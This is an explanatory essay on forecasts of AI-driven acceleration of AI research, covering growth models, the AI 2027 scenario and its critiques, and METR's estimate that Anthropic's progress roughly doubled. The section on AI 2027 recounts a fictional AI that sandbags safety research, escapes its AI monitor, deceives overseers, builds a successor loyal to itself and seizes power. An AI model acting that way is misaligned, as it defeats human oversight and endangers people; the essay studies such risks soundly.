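Ord notes that the standard models describe an explosion in the amount of AI labour. They assume that AI can already do the research and that it becomes cheaper to run, which allows more copies. Making AI more intelligent might help more, but it is much harder to express in an equation.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, from October 2026, separates the two. In its model, efficiency is how much research AI gets done per chip on tasks it can do, and capability is the share of research tasks it can do at all. Each has its own version of *r*:

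*r* for efficiency = *g*(efficiency) / *g*(research)

*r* for capability = *g*(automation) / [(1 − σ) × *g*(research)].

Here *g* is a yearly growth rate, and *g*(automation) is the rate at which the share of tasks left to people shrinks. Both versions of *r* must be above 1 for an explosion. People become the bottleneck if AI needs less computing power for the tasks it can already do but doesn't learn new ones. If it only learns new tasks, the company has to spread the same chips over more and more work.

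The efficiency figure is 1.07, based on AI becoming about 2.5 times more efficient each year while research staff at leading companies grow about 2.4-fold. The capability figure is 3.45 and relies on METR's measurements of the length of tasks that AI can complete. By the paper's estimate, each doubling of that length lets AI take over about 60 percent of the research work that people still do. The capability figure counts only the growth in task length that comes from software, which is just under half of the total.

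Both central estimates pass the test, one of them barely. With inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges, an explosion occurs in 49 percent of cases, and efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80 percent. The paper cautions against treating the 49 percent as a probability. The rate of efficiency progress accounts for more of the uncertainty than all the other inputs combined. An explosion never occurs in the fifth of cases where this rate is slowest, but occurs in 85 percent of the fifth where it is fastest. AI companies could measure this rate much better than outsiders can.

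The model leaves out both the chips needed for experiments and the time needed for training, which is a large gap. It also assumes that higher-quality work can always be traded for more work on the same task. But it is useful for thinking about the automated stage, because an explosion is possible in the model even though AI never does all the research, as long as the human share shrinks quickly enough. Progress could then begin to run away while people were still doing some of the work.

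A July 2026 working paper by Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, reaches a similar result for software and hardware together. As Chan and colleagues describe it, fast enough automation of both kinds of research could in principle cause an explosion even if some tasks remained hard to automate. Hardware research has had high returns, though Davidson thinks his estimates of them may be too high because they include gains that came from manufacturing experience rather than research. Including hardware makes an explosion easier to sustain but ties it to how fast factories can be built and equipped. It also doesn't settle which tasks will prove hard to automate, and there are no data on that.

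### How much progress in a year

Chan and colleagues calculate how quickly progress would accelerate if recent estimates of *r* held and nothing else slowed it. They start from the present pace, with training efficiency doubling every 4.5 months. Each doubling would then take 76 percent as long as the last, and progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half.

The calculation depends on how much extra researchers speed up progress, as well as on *r*. It uses an average estimate that doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by about 2.6, although economists usually assume that extra researchers get in each other's way. If doubling the researchers only doubled progress, and *r* stayed the same, reaching the tenfold pace would take nearly two years. But the calculation also leaves out the sudden arrival of millions of AI researchers, which could make the first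 doublings much quicker.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimated in August 2026 that automated research would bring four to five years of AI progress in one year. That is close to the threshold Davidson used in April 2025, when he put the chance of an explosion at 10 to 40 percent. To count as an explosion, Davidson required a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute within a year, with no new chips. A rise of that size would ordinarily have taken four to five years, because training runs were then growing about fourfold and becoming three or four times more efficient each year. Greenblatt's figure is easier to reach than Davidson's because a real company would also be adding chips.

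Such a year wouldn't require *r* to be above 1. Eth and Davidson give an example in which *r* is 0.9 and the first doubling takes only three days. The first year then brings about five years of progress at today's rate, the second brings a year and a half, and the third brings one. With *r* above 1, the second year would bring more progress than the first, unless software had already reached its limits. During the first year, outside observers might not be able to tell whether *r* was above 1.

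## AI 2027 and the forecasts that followed it

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes month by month what people inside a fictional AI company, OpenBrain, do as progress accelerates, which estimates of *r* leave out. OpenBrain's competitors are three to nine months behind. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, led the project, and Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it livelier. Eli Lifland, a forecaster and co-author, explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that many people were talking about an AI takeover without working through how one would happen.

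AI 2027 places AGI in 2027 because its authors thought that was the single most likely year. Their median dates were somewhat later, and they thought the events of that year could plausibly unfold up to five times faster or slower than in the story.

### How the researchers lose their place

The scenario rates each AI system by its "progress multiplier", which is the number of weeks people would need without AI to do the software research they can do in one week with it. Better software accounts for about half of AI progress and more computing power for the other half, so a multiplier of 10 makes AI progress as a whole only about five times as fast.

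| Date in the scenario | System | Multiplier | What OpenBrain's researchers do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 | Do the research and give AI small coding tasks |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 | Manage a team of AI agents each |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 | Choose what to study while AI writes the code |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, improved | 10 | Mostly watch, though the best still contribute |
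| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 | Struggle to follow the work at all |

In AI 2027, Agent-2 is almost as good as the best people at designing and running experiments. It is weaker at research taste, which means judging what to study and which experiments to run. Its taste is better than that of only about a quarter of OpenBrain's scientists. By March, 200,000 copies of Agent-3 do as much coding as 50,000 of the best human programmers would if they worked 30 times faster. Software research still goes only four times as fast as it would without AI, because coding isn't the only part that takes time. OpenBrain keeps its engineers to manage the agents. Taste is hard to train because it takes a long time to find out whether a research decision was good.

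People stop understanding the research before they stop contributing to it. In April they need several days to check what Agent-3 does in one, so they leave much of the checking to Agent-2. They also can't read Agent-3's thoughts. Current models reason in text, and each word or part of a word carries only about 17 bits of information. Agent-3 instead feeds its internal state back into itself. That state could carry over a thousand times as much information, but humans can't read it. AI 2027 acknowledges that the first AI to automate research might still think in mostly honest English. The AI's flaws would then be much easier to notice, and the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic".

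In AI 2027, most of the staff can't usefully contribute by June, and some do harm by micromanaging their AI teams. The best researchers work in shifts around the clock and wake up each day to another week's worth of progress. When they suggest an idea, AI has often tested it three weeks earlier and found it unpromising. Still, research would slow by half if they all left.

That changes in September. A single copy of Agent-4 is better at AI research than any person, and 300,000 copies run at about 50 times human thinking speed, so each does about a year of thinking every week. OpenBrain's researchers are now about as involved in the work as a board of directors is in the daily running of a company.

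Agent-4 also has the wrong goals. Its training rewarded success at difficult tasks, and rewarded honesty only where somebody could check it. Agent-3 is supposed to monitor Agent-4 but can no longer follow its reasoning. It discovers, however, that adding random noise to Agent-4 makes it better at some safety research, which suggests Agent-4 had been deliberately doing that work badly. The human safety researchers write a memo about this and other warning signs. Someone leaks it to the *New York Times*, and in October a committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether OpenBrain should keep using Agent-4.

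### The two endings

In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. OpenBrain retrains Agent-4 just enough to make the warning signs go away. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals instead of the company's. When people ask about the research, it pretends the work is too complicated for them. December 2027 is probably the last month when people could have regained control. In 2028 Agent-5 still needs permission for major decisions, but officials almost always give it. The American and Chinese systems secretly strike a deal, and robots build factories over much of the planet. In mid-2030 the AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons because people are in its way.

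In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes the other way. OpenBrain limits the shared memory through which copies of Agent-4 coordinate and brings in outside safety researchers, who discover that Agent-4 has been trying to make its successor loyal to itself. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds weaker systems whose reasoning people can follow. The American government gives OpenBrain its rivals' computing power so that it can slow down without losing its lead over China. Superintelligence still arrives, but people keep control of it.

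People don't go back to doing the research in either ending. The endings differ in whether anyone can still check the AI's work when it starts to design its successors. AI 2027 presents the slowdown as the better choice but doesn't recommend either ending as a plan.

### From years of human research to months

The scenario bases its pace in 2027 on a separate forecast, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025). It assumes that a superhuman coder exists in March 2027 and that nobody increases the computing power used for training after that, then estimates the time between four milestones.

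A superhuman coder does the coding in AI research as well as an AI company's best programmer, but 30 times faster. It is also cheap enough for the company to run 30 times as many copies as it has researchers. A superhuman AI researcher meets the same standard for all AI research. A superintelligent AI researcher is twice as far above the best human researcher as that person is above the company's typical researcher. Superintelligence has a comparable lead over the best people in every field.

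For each gap, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how long people would take to cross it without help from AI. They then shorten that time by a multiplier that grows as the AI improves.

| Gap | Years with people only | Multiplier, start to end | Median time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman researcher | 4 | 5 to 25 | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman to superintelligent researcher | 19 | 25 to 250 | 0.3 years |
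| Superintelligent researcher to superintelligence | 95 | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years |

Take the first gap. If the multiplier stayed at 5, four years of human research would take 4/5 of a year, or just under ten months. But it rises to 25 along the way, so each year's worth of research goes faster than the last:

| Year of human-only research | Typical multiplier | Time with AI |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 2.0 months |
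| Second | 9 | 1.3 months |
| Third | 14 | 0.9 months |
| Fourth | 20 | 0.6 months |
| All four | | 4.8 months |

Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulations give a slightly lower median, partly because they include a 15 percent chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher. If it isn't, Kokotajlo and Lifland think it might need new training exercises, which would take people about two years to develop. It might instead need exercises that use far more computing power, or a scientific advance, either of which would take people about five years.

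The multipliers are mostly guesswork. To get the 5, Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed how much a company would gain from concentrating its chips on its best project, running smaller experiments, catching bugs early and testing more things at once. Multiplying these guesses together gave 5.8, which they rounded down. The same method gave a multiplier of 417 for the superhuman researcher. They thought this was far too high and instead used two estimates based on small surveys, 24 and 26. They acknowledge that the absurd 417 is also a reason to doubt the 5.

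The later gaps are even less certain. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80 percent range for the third gap is 2.4 years to a million years of human research. Their median forecast for superintelligence is April 2028, about a year after the superhuman coder, but their 80 percent range runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100.

### How much depends on r

Kokotajlo and Lifland calculate the 19 years for the second gap by supposing that it takes ten years of research at the 2025 pace to build AI as good as OpenBrain's typical researcher, and five more to match its best. That step multiplies total research by 1.5. The next step is twice as large by definition, so it multiplies the total by 1.5 twice, from 15 years to about 34.

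This is equivalent to an *r* of about 4, whereas Davidson's estimate at the time was 1.2. The calendar times below use the same formula, with the multiplier still rising from 25 to 250:

| *r* | Years with people only | Time with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 19 | 3.6 months |
| 2.3 | 60 | 11 months |
| 1.2 | about 520 | about 8 years |

At Davidson's value of *r*, the automated research that takes months in the scenario would take most of a decade. The starting speed also matters a great deal. In Eth and Davidson's example, ten doublings take about six months at the same *r* because the first doubling is much faster.

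Kokotajlo and Lifland defend their higher value by arguing that Davidson mostly measures how much less compute it takes to match an old system. They say new algorithms also do things that the old ones could hardly do with any amount of compute. They compare this to Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, who could study for billions of years and still lose to the best chess programs. Davidson doubles *r* to allow for new abilities, but they consider that increase too small. They are probably right that efficiency figures miss something, but nobody has measured how much.

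### Bottlenecks

Kokotajlo and Lifland also reply to critics who rely on Amdahl's law. If running experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI can't make experiments run faster, the law seems to limit progress to twice its old pace. But an AI with excellent research taste could choose experiments that are each three times as informative, and progress would triple even if no experiment ran faster. This is a good answer to the simple form of the objection, but it requires AI to have much better taste than the best people, and the evidence that this is possible comes mostly from how much researchers differ from one another.

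Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* gives the sceptics' response. Smarter researchers might well get more out of the same chips, but then an intelligence explosion can't start until AI is smarter than human researchers. This is hard to reconcile with the AI 2027 scenario, where research is already going ten times as fast in June, when the best human researchers still have better taste than the AI.

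### titotal's critique of the timelines model

Kokotajlo and Lifland took the arrival of the superhuman coder as given, and a separate model was meant to show that it could plausibly arrive in 2027. The most thorough criticism of that model came from titotal (2025), a pseudonymous computational physicist, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*.

The model extended METR's measurements of the length of task that AI can complete. In one version, to which the forecasters gave about 40 percent of the weight, each doubling of that length took 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next takes 4.05 and the one after that about 3.6. The sum of the whole endless series is

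4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months.

The curve therefore reaches infinitely long tasks in under four years, whatever the starting task length. When titotal used the formula to calculate the task length for 2030, the answer was a complex number. Another critic changed the starting length from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still 2026.

The date thus depended heavily on the 10 percent, but the forecasters hadn't included any uncertainty about it or properly explained where it came from. titotal found their arguments for the curve weak, and thought one of them counted against it. The forecasters had noted that companies now release models sooner after training than they used to. That would make progress look faster than it was, because METR dates each model by its release.

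Lifland dropped that argument and added uncertainty about the 10 percent. Further changes in July 2025 made the model's median about a year and a half later. He still thought the model was the "least bad" one, and that publishing it let others criticise and improve it. In *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was grateful for the critique but thought titotal sometimes went too far in demanding that models match past data.

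titotal was right about the curve. A model that gives nearly the same date for any starting point can't be good evidence for that date. This doesn't make 2027 implausible, but readers had less reason to believe in it than the elaborate graphs suggested.

### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the authors' organisation, the AI Futures Project, replaced the old method with the AI Futures Model, which covers the whole path from present systems to superintelligence. AI first takes over coding, then acquires research taste, and then improves itself with little human help. The new milestones mostly depend on what a company would choose to do:

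- Automated Coder (AC): AI that the company would keep in preference to all its human software engineers.
- Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR): AI that the company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The 2025 forecast used the same name for something more demanding, with 30 times the speed and 30 times the numbers.
- Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI): AI better than the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

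The model originally used METR's measurements to estimate how much effective compute an AC would need. Its authors later described "huge weaknesses" in this approach. They didn't know what task length an AC would have to manage, or whether any finite length would be enough. People also disagreed about how sharply the trend would curve upward, an assumption that could change the date enormously. titotal had made much the same complaint.

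In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two more methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on coding uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up their software engineers. They preferred coding uplift. The simple version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo thought that AI was making engineers about twice as productive and that an AC would make them 20 times as productive. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings. At his estimate of five months per doubling, an AC would arrive in 21 months, or May 2028.

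The current uplift and its growth rate are both uncertain. METR had measured an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which it considered too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. In a survey, Anthropic's staff had reported a fourfold uplift, which was probably too high. Anthropic's surveys also suggested a doubling time of about 3.5 months, which would bring the date forward to late 2027.

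### Later dates, then earlier ones

The forecasts got longer after the scenario came out and shorter during 2026. These are the median dates for an AC:

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Around the end of 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives several reasons for the change in April. New models had continued METR's fast trend, and both forecasters shortened their estimates of its doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he reduced the task length he thought an AC would need from three years to one. That removes about 1.6 doublings, which would bring his date forward by around six months on its own. Some of the change therefore came from lowering the requirement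 for an AC rather than from faster progress.

The August forecasts assume companies go as fast as is technically possible. They are also much less precise than the medians suggest. Lifland's 80 percent range runs from June 2027 to October 2070.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compares the forecasters' own scenario with what happened. They found that measurable progress was going at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, an estimate they raised to about 75 percent in July and to between 70 and 90 percent in August. At 65 percent, the scenario's 2027 takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The most important measure, the uplift from AI, was much further behind than the average. Early in the year, they estimated that it was only 17 percent of what the scenario had predicted by then. Benchmark scores and data centre construction had largely kept the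 average up.

### The November update

In November, after METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as it used to be, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) sharply revised the earlier forecasts. It concluded that AI's own contribution was making AI progress as a whole, not just in software, 1.7 times as fast. This put the acceleration five months ahead of the scenario.

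All the authors now thought SAR would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down, and they urgently called for such a slowdown. They put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had put the chance of SAR before 2029 at only 50 percent.

They used several methods to estimate when SAR would arrive:

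| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold acceleration in November | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift for each point on an index of AI capability | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures for how far it has automated each kind of task | Late 2027 |
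| A simple model by Davidson, if software alone can drive an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Extending the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The methods disagree partly because most of them leave out the further acceleration that better AI would cause. For instance, the straight-line estimate for research taste simply extends the recent pace. In the AI Futures Model, progress accelerates as AI takes over more of the research, so its date is earlier.

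They also differ in how good they assume AI already is. In most of the model's surviving runs, AI's research taste already matched a typical researcher's by September 2026, because that is how the model usually produces a 1.7-fold acceleration. Also requiring a 1.2-fold acceleration in May moved the date later, because in many of the runs AI's contribution had grown more steeply than these two figures imply. The latest date comes from assuming that labour uplift grows exponentially. The forecasters suspect that this assumption is too cautious, but that the staff reports behind it may be too optimistic.

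The agreement on 2027 is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the methods rely on METR's estimate or on data from Anthropic. A mistake about that company would affect them together. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that other people also moved their dates, and that Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Many people remained sceptical.

### What the four percent means

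Less than three months before the November update, the AI Futures Model gave under a 4 percent chance of AI making progress at least 1.7 times as fast by November 2026, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three authors'. By the time of the update, the authors believed this was already happening.

Events with a 4 percent chance can happen, and METR's estimate may be wrong. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if total progress was only 1.3 times as fast as before, in which case the model did much better. But if the estimate is about right, the model was probably missing something important. The authors looked for the cause but reached no firm conclusion.

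In August, the forecasters had been encouraged that their three methods of dating the AC gave similar answers. But this agreement did little to rule out this error, because the methods differed only in how they estimated when AI would automate coding and shared the rest of the model, including the part that models how better AI speeds up research.

The failure also makes the February 2027 date hard to trust. The date comes from discarding nearly all of the model's runs and keeping the few that matched METR's estimate, which makes sense only if those runs match it for the right reasons. In most of them, progress is fast because AI has good research taste. If progress is instead fast because coding agents help more than the model assumes, AI may still have poor taste, and SAR could be much further away.

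## How much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic in 2026

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it used to, and that most of the speed-up came from AI helping with the research. The forecasts that changed that month did so largely because of this estimate. Earlier estimates had come from AI companies themselves or from outsiders who could see only released models, so this is the best evidence yet on the assisted stage. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

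### What METR saw and what Anthropic redacted

METR's team spent eleven weeks on the assessment, from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic staff. A Korean account, PyTorchKR's *METR의 Anthropic 내부 AI R&D 가속 평가* (2026), lists the data they saw. Anthropic supplied measurements from the main stages of training, figures for the computing power it used for training in each area, and benchmark scores for unreleased models. It also shared its own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts for a future model.

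METR called this access unprecedented, but the team had to ask for each item, and Anthropic refused a few requests as too sensitive. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither asked for nor got a chance to try the unreleased models. The original plan also included checking how Anthropic divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic dropped that check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion.

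The full report is about 100 pages long, and the public version is shorter and redacted. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists what is missing, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That worry is reasonable, but the redactions leave readers relying on METR's judgment more than METR thought ideal.

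METR's independence therefore matters a good deal. It took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of Anthropic's models for data analysis. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it might lose access to companies in future for criticising the redactions.

### Estimating a change of slope

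METR uses "acceleration" to mean the ratio of the new growth rate to the old one. If an index used to rise by 15 points a year and now rises by 30, the acceleration is 2. For exponential growth, the ratio applies to the exponent. If a quantity used to triple every year, an acceleration of 2 makes it grow ninefold a year, because two years of tripling now happen in one.

The index is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI designed the original to combine many benchmarks into a single score. A statistical model estimates each AI system's ability and each benchmark's difficulty, so researchers can compare systems tested on different benchmarks. METR dated each model by when most of Anthropic's employees could start using it, which put unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones.

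In METR's main analysis, scores rose by about 15 points a year until October 2025 and by about 29 points a year afterwards. The second rate is 1.9 times the first (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so in the following year Anthropic made nearly two years of progress at its old pace.

That interval is too narrow, because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa notes that it leaves out the choice of which models to include. Benchmark scores also have no natural unit, so the statistician has to assume how difficulty is spread across tasks. That assumption determines whether going from 50 to 60 percent on one test is a bigger step than going from 20 to 30 percent on a harder one. When METR varied such choices, the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

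The date chosen for the break also affects the result, especially when few models come after it. Anthropic made a similar calculation in spring 2026, when its Mythos Preview model appeared. The slope rose by a factor of 1.9 with the break at Claude Opus 4.5, and by a factor of 4.3 with the break at the next model, Opus 4.6.

Mythos belongs to a larger class of model than Opus, and moving to a bigger model can give a company a single jump in its scores without its research going any faster. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) accepts that such a jump could explain the scores of the public models alone, but argues that it can't explain those of the unreleased models, which kept rising quickly after Mythos. There may have been both a jump and faster progress. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos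 and a change of slope, and found that this fitted quite well with a slope only 1.63 times the old one.

When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make their scores a poor guide to Anthropic's progress. There isn't enough public evidence to tell which is right.

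### METR's judgment and its guess about the cause

METR's headline conclusion is a judgment based on both the measured 1.9 and the redacted evidence. Most of the METR staff on the project thought that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. Beforehand, they had thought such a large acceleration unlikely, because ideas get harder to find and much of the research depends on computing power.

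"Well-specified tasks" have clear instructions and an answer somebody can grade. METR was less sure that progress had accelerated as much on broader, vaguer work, which includes most decisions about what to research. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, meaning models already score near the maximum. METR had the same trouble with public models two weeks later, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities that matter for AI research were growing fast and getting harder to measure.

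To work out how much of the acceleration is due to AI, METR needed a third growth rate, which is how fast Anthropic would be progressing in October 2026 without AI. Nobody can observe that rate. PyTorchKR gives METR's invented example of a quantity that used to double every year, now grows ninefold every year, and would triple every year without AI. Growth has sped up since the earlier period by a factor of log 9 / log 2, or about 3.2. The factor due to AI is log 9 / log 3, or 2.

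METR guessed that about 80 percent of Anthropic's current acceleration was due to AI. As a rough illustration, suppose the pace has gone from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 0.8 of the rise. Without AI the pace would be 1.2, so AI is making progress about 1.7 times as fast (2/1.2). The AI Futures Project used the same figure in its November update.

Some of the reasoning behind the 80 percent is public. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the most obvious alternative explanation, had not caused the acceleration. It thought other factors had played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's part had grown since. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share. *AI is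 dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra 2026) says that METR's reasons for thinking the share was so large are among the redactions. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the full report.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), by a pseudonymous writer, offers the best alternative explanation. Anthropic may have benefited from training models to reason at length, as OpenAI had a year earlier. OpenAI's scores on the ordinary Epoch index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it started this kind of training. The slope of Anthropic's scores also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, since the agents of 2024 were too weak.

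METR saw data on Anthropic's training that could help test this idea, and it accepted that other factors mattered at first. But OpenAI's scores kept rising at their faster rate after 2024 without much help from coding agents. A year of fast progress at Anthropic therefore isn't enough to show that AI sustained it, and the 80 percent has to depend on evidence outsiders can't see.

According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the details of this finding too. Even with the details, the finding would be weak evidence about the longer run, because in Davidson's formula a tenfold rise in labour gives nearly the same speed-up with a distant cap as with no cap.

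People were still essential to the research. METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers had seen "signs of life". Anthropic publishes an index of how far it has automated AI R&D. The writer Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolated from it and projected that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027.

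### Doubled progress takes far more than doubled productivity

As Cotra explains, if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as productive.

Firstly, training compute isn't growing any faster than before, so better algorithms have to supply the whole acceleration. If each used to provide half of the growth in effective compute, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for the total to double:

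½ × 3 + ½ × 1 = 2.

If algorithms used to provide two thirds of the growth, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Secondly, researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Suppose labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so that

pace of software progress = √(labour × computing power for experiments).

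With the same computing power, labour then has to rise by the square of the acceleration in software. A range of 2 to 3 for software becomes 4 to 9 for labour. The table applies the same steps to the range of results that METR wouldn't find surprising, with algorithms providing half of the earlier growth:

| Overall pace of progress | Pace of software progress | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
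| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 1.7 times | 2.4 times | 5.8 times |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times |

Seemingly modest uncertainty about pace therefore means great uncertainty about what AI is doing for researchers. With a speedup of 1.3 times, AI is a very good assistant, but with a speedup of 3 times, people without it could hardly take part in the research.

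These figures describe the moment when the acceleration starts. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster, so a single rise in productivity speeds up progress only temporarily. Productivity has to keep rising to sustain the new pace. METR therefore cares more about whether uplift has started to grow faster than about how high it is. Cotra concludes that after several months of fast progress, Anthropic's researchers may need an uplift of about 10, though it could be substantially more or less.

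A tenfold uplift would be a bigger gain than giving each researcher a team of ten, because ten people working on a problem get in one another's way. Cotra compares it to researchers living through ten days for every calendar day. Anthropic probably couldn't have achieved that no matter how many people it hired.

### Eight times as much code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a company handing over a growing share of AI development to AI. Anthropic also reported that in the second quarter of 2026 each contributor merged eight times as much code a day as contributors did between 2021 and 2024. In July, Thomas Kwa of METR modelled what this might mean for research. The modelling was Kwa's own, and some colleagues disagreed with it.

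Eight times the code doesn't mean eight times the research, since researchers also read, think and run experiments. Kwa assumed that they used to spend half their time on coding and that AI helps with nothing else. If *M* is the increase in code and β is the share of time that coding used to take, the simplest economic model gives

researcher uplift = *M*^β = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8.

This model assumes that researchers still spend half their time coding. In reality they might do less of it, because the code is finished sooner, or more of it, because each hour now produces so much. That depends on σ, here how easily extra code can make up for less of everything else. Kwa tried a range of values:

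| σ | Coding speed-up per hour | Time spent coding now | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 times | 3.5% | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.1 |

The uplift hardly depends on how well code can replace other work. If code can't replace it, researchers must have spent less of their time coding, so AI must have made them extraordinarily fast at it for them to produce eight times as much code. If code is a good replacement, they must be coding nearly all day, and the speed-up per hour is smaller. The two effects almost cancel, partly by luck. They cancel best when output has risen by a factor of *e*², about 7.4.

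Lines of code may overstate the rise in output, because AI may need more lines to do the same job. In a METR trial from early 2025, developers with AI wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task. If Anthropic's code is 1.8 times as wordy as it was, the eightfold rise in code per person is only about a 4.4-fold rise in output, and Kwa's estimate of uplift falls to roughly 2. People also write code they wouldn't have bothered with before, such as a web page for looking at their own results. Kwa didn't think wordiness could explain most of the rise, because AI was already writing most of the code at the end of 2025, when code per person was 2.5 times the old level, and that figure then rose to 5.8 and 8 times within two quarters. Kwa settled on an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone, and help with other work would add to that.

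How much faster this makes research depends on the formula. Kwa used Ryan Greenblatt's, in which the pace of research is proportional to labour to the power 0.55. With that formula, an uplift of 2.8 makes research about 1.8 times as fast, and doubling the pace takes an uplift of about 3.5. Cotra's requirement is higher mainly because she also counts progress from training compute, which AI hasn't sped up. On the assumptions in the table of paces above, an uplift of 2.8 would make overall progress only about 1.3 times as fast. So the code figures are consistent with METR's range, but for mid-2026 they fit its lower half at least as well as they fit a doubling.

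Anthropic's staff report far larger speedups. In informal emoji polls in October, they said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Cotra notes how well it matches her estimate of 10, but people are poor judges of their own productivity. When METR surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent said AI made them 3 times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, because people use AI for jobs that it does quickly but that aren't worth much. If the same proportion holds at Anthropic, a 12-fold speedup makes the staff's work something like 6 to 8 times as valuable. Even that may be too high, since developers in an earlier METR study thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had slowed them down by about as much.

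### The August risk report and Anthropic's threshold

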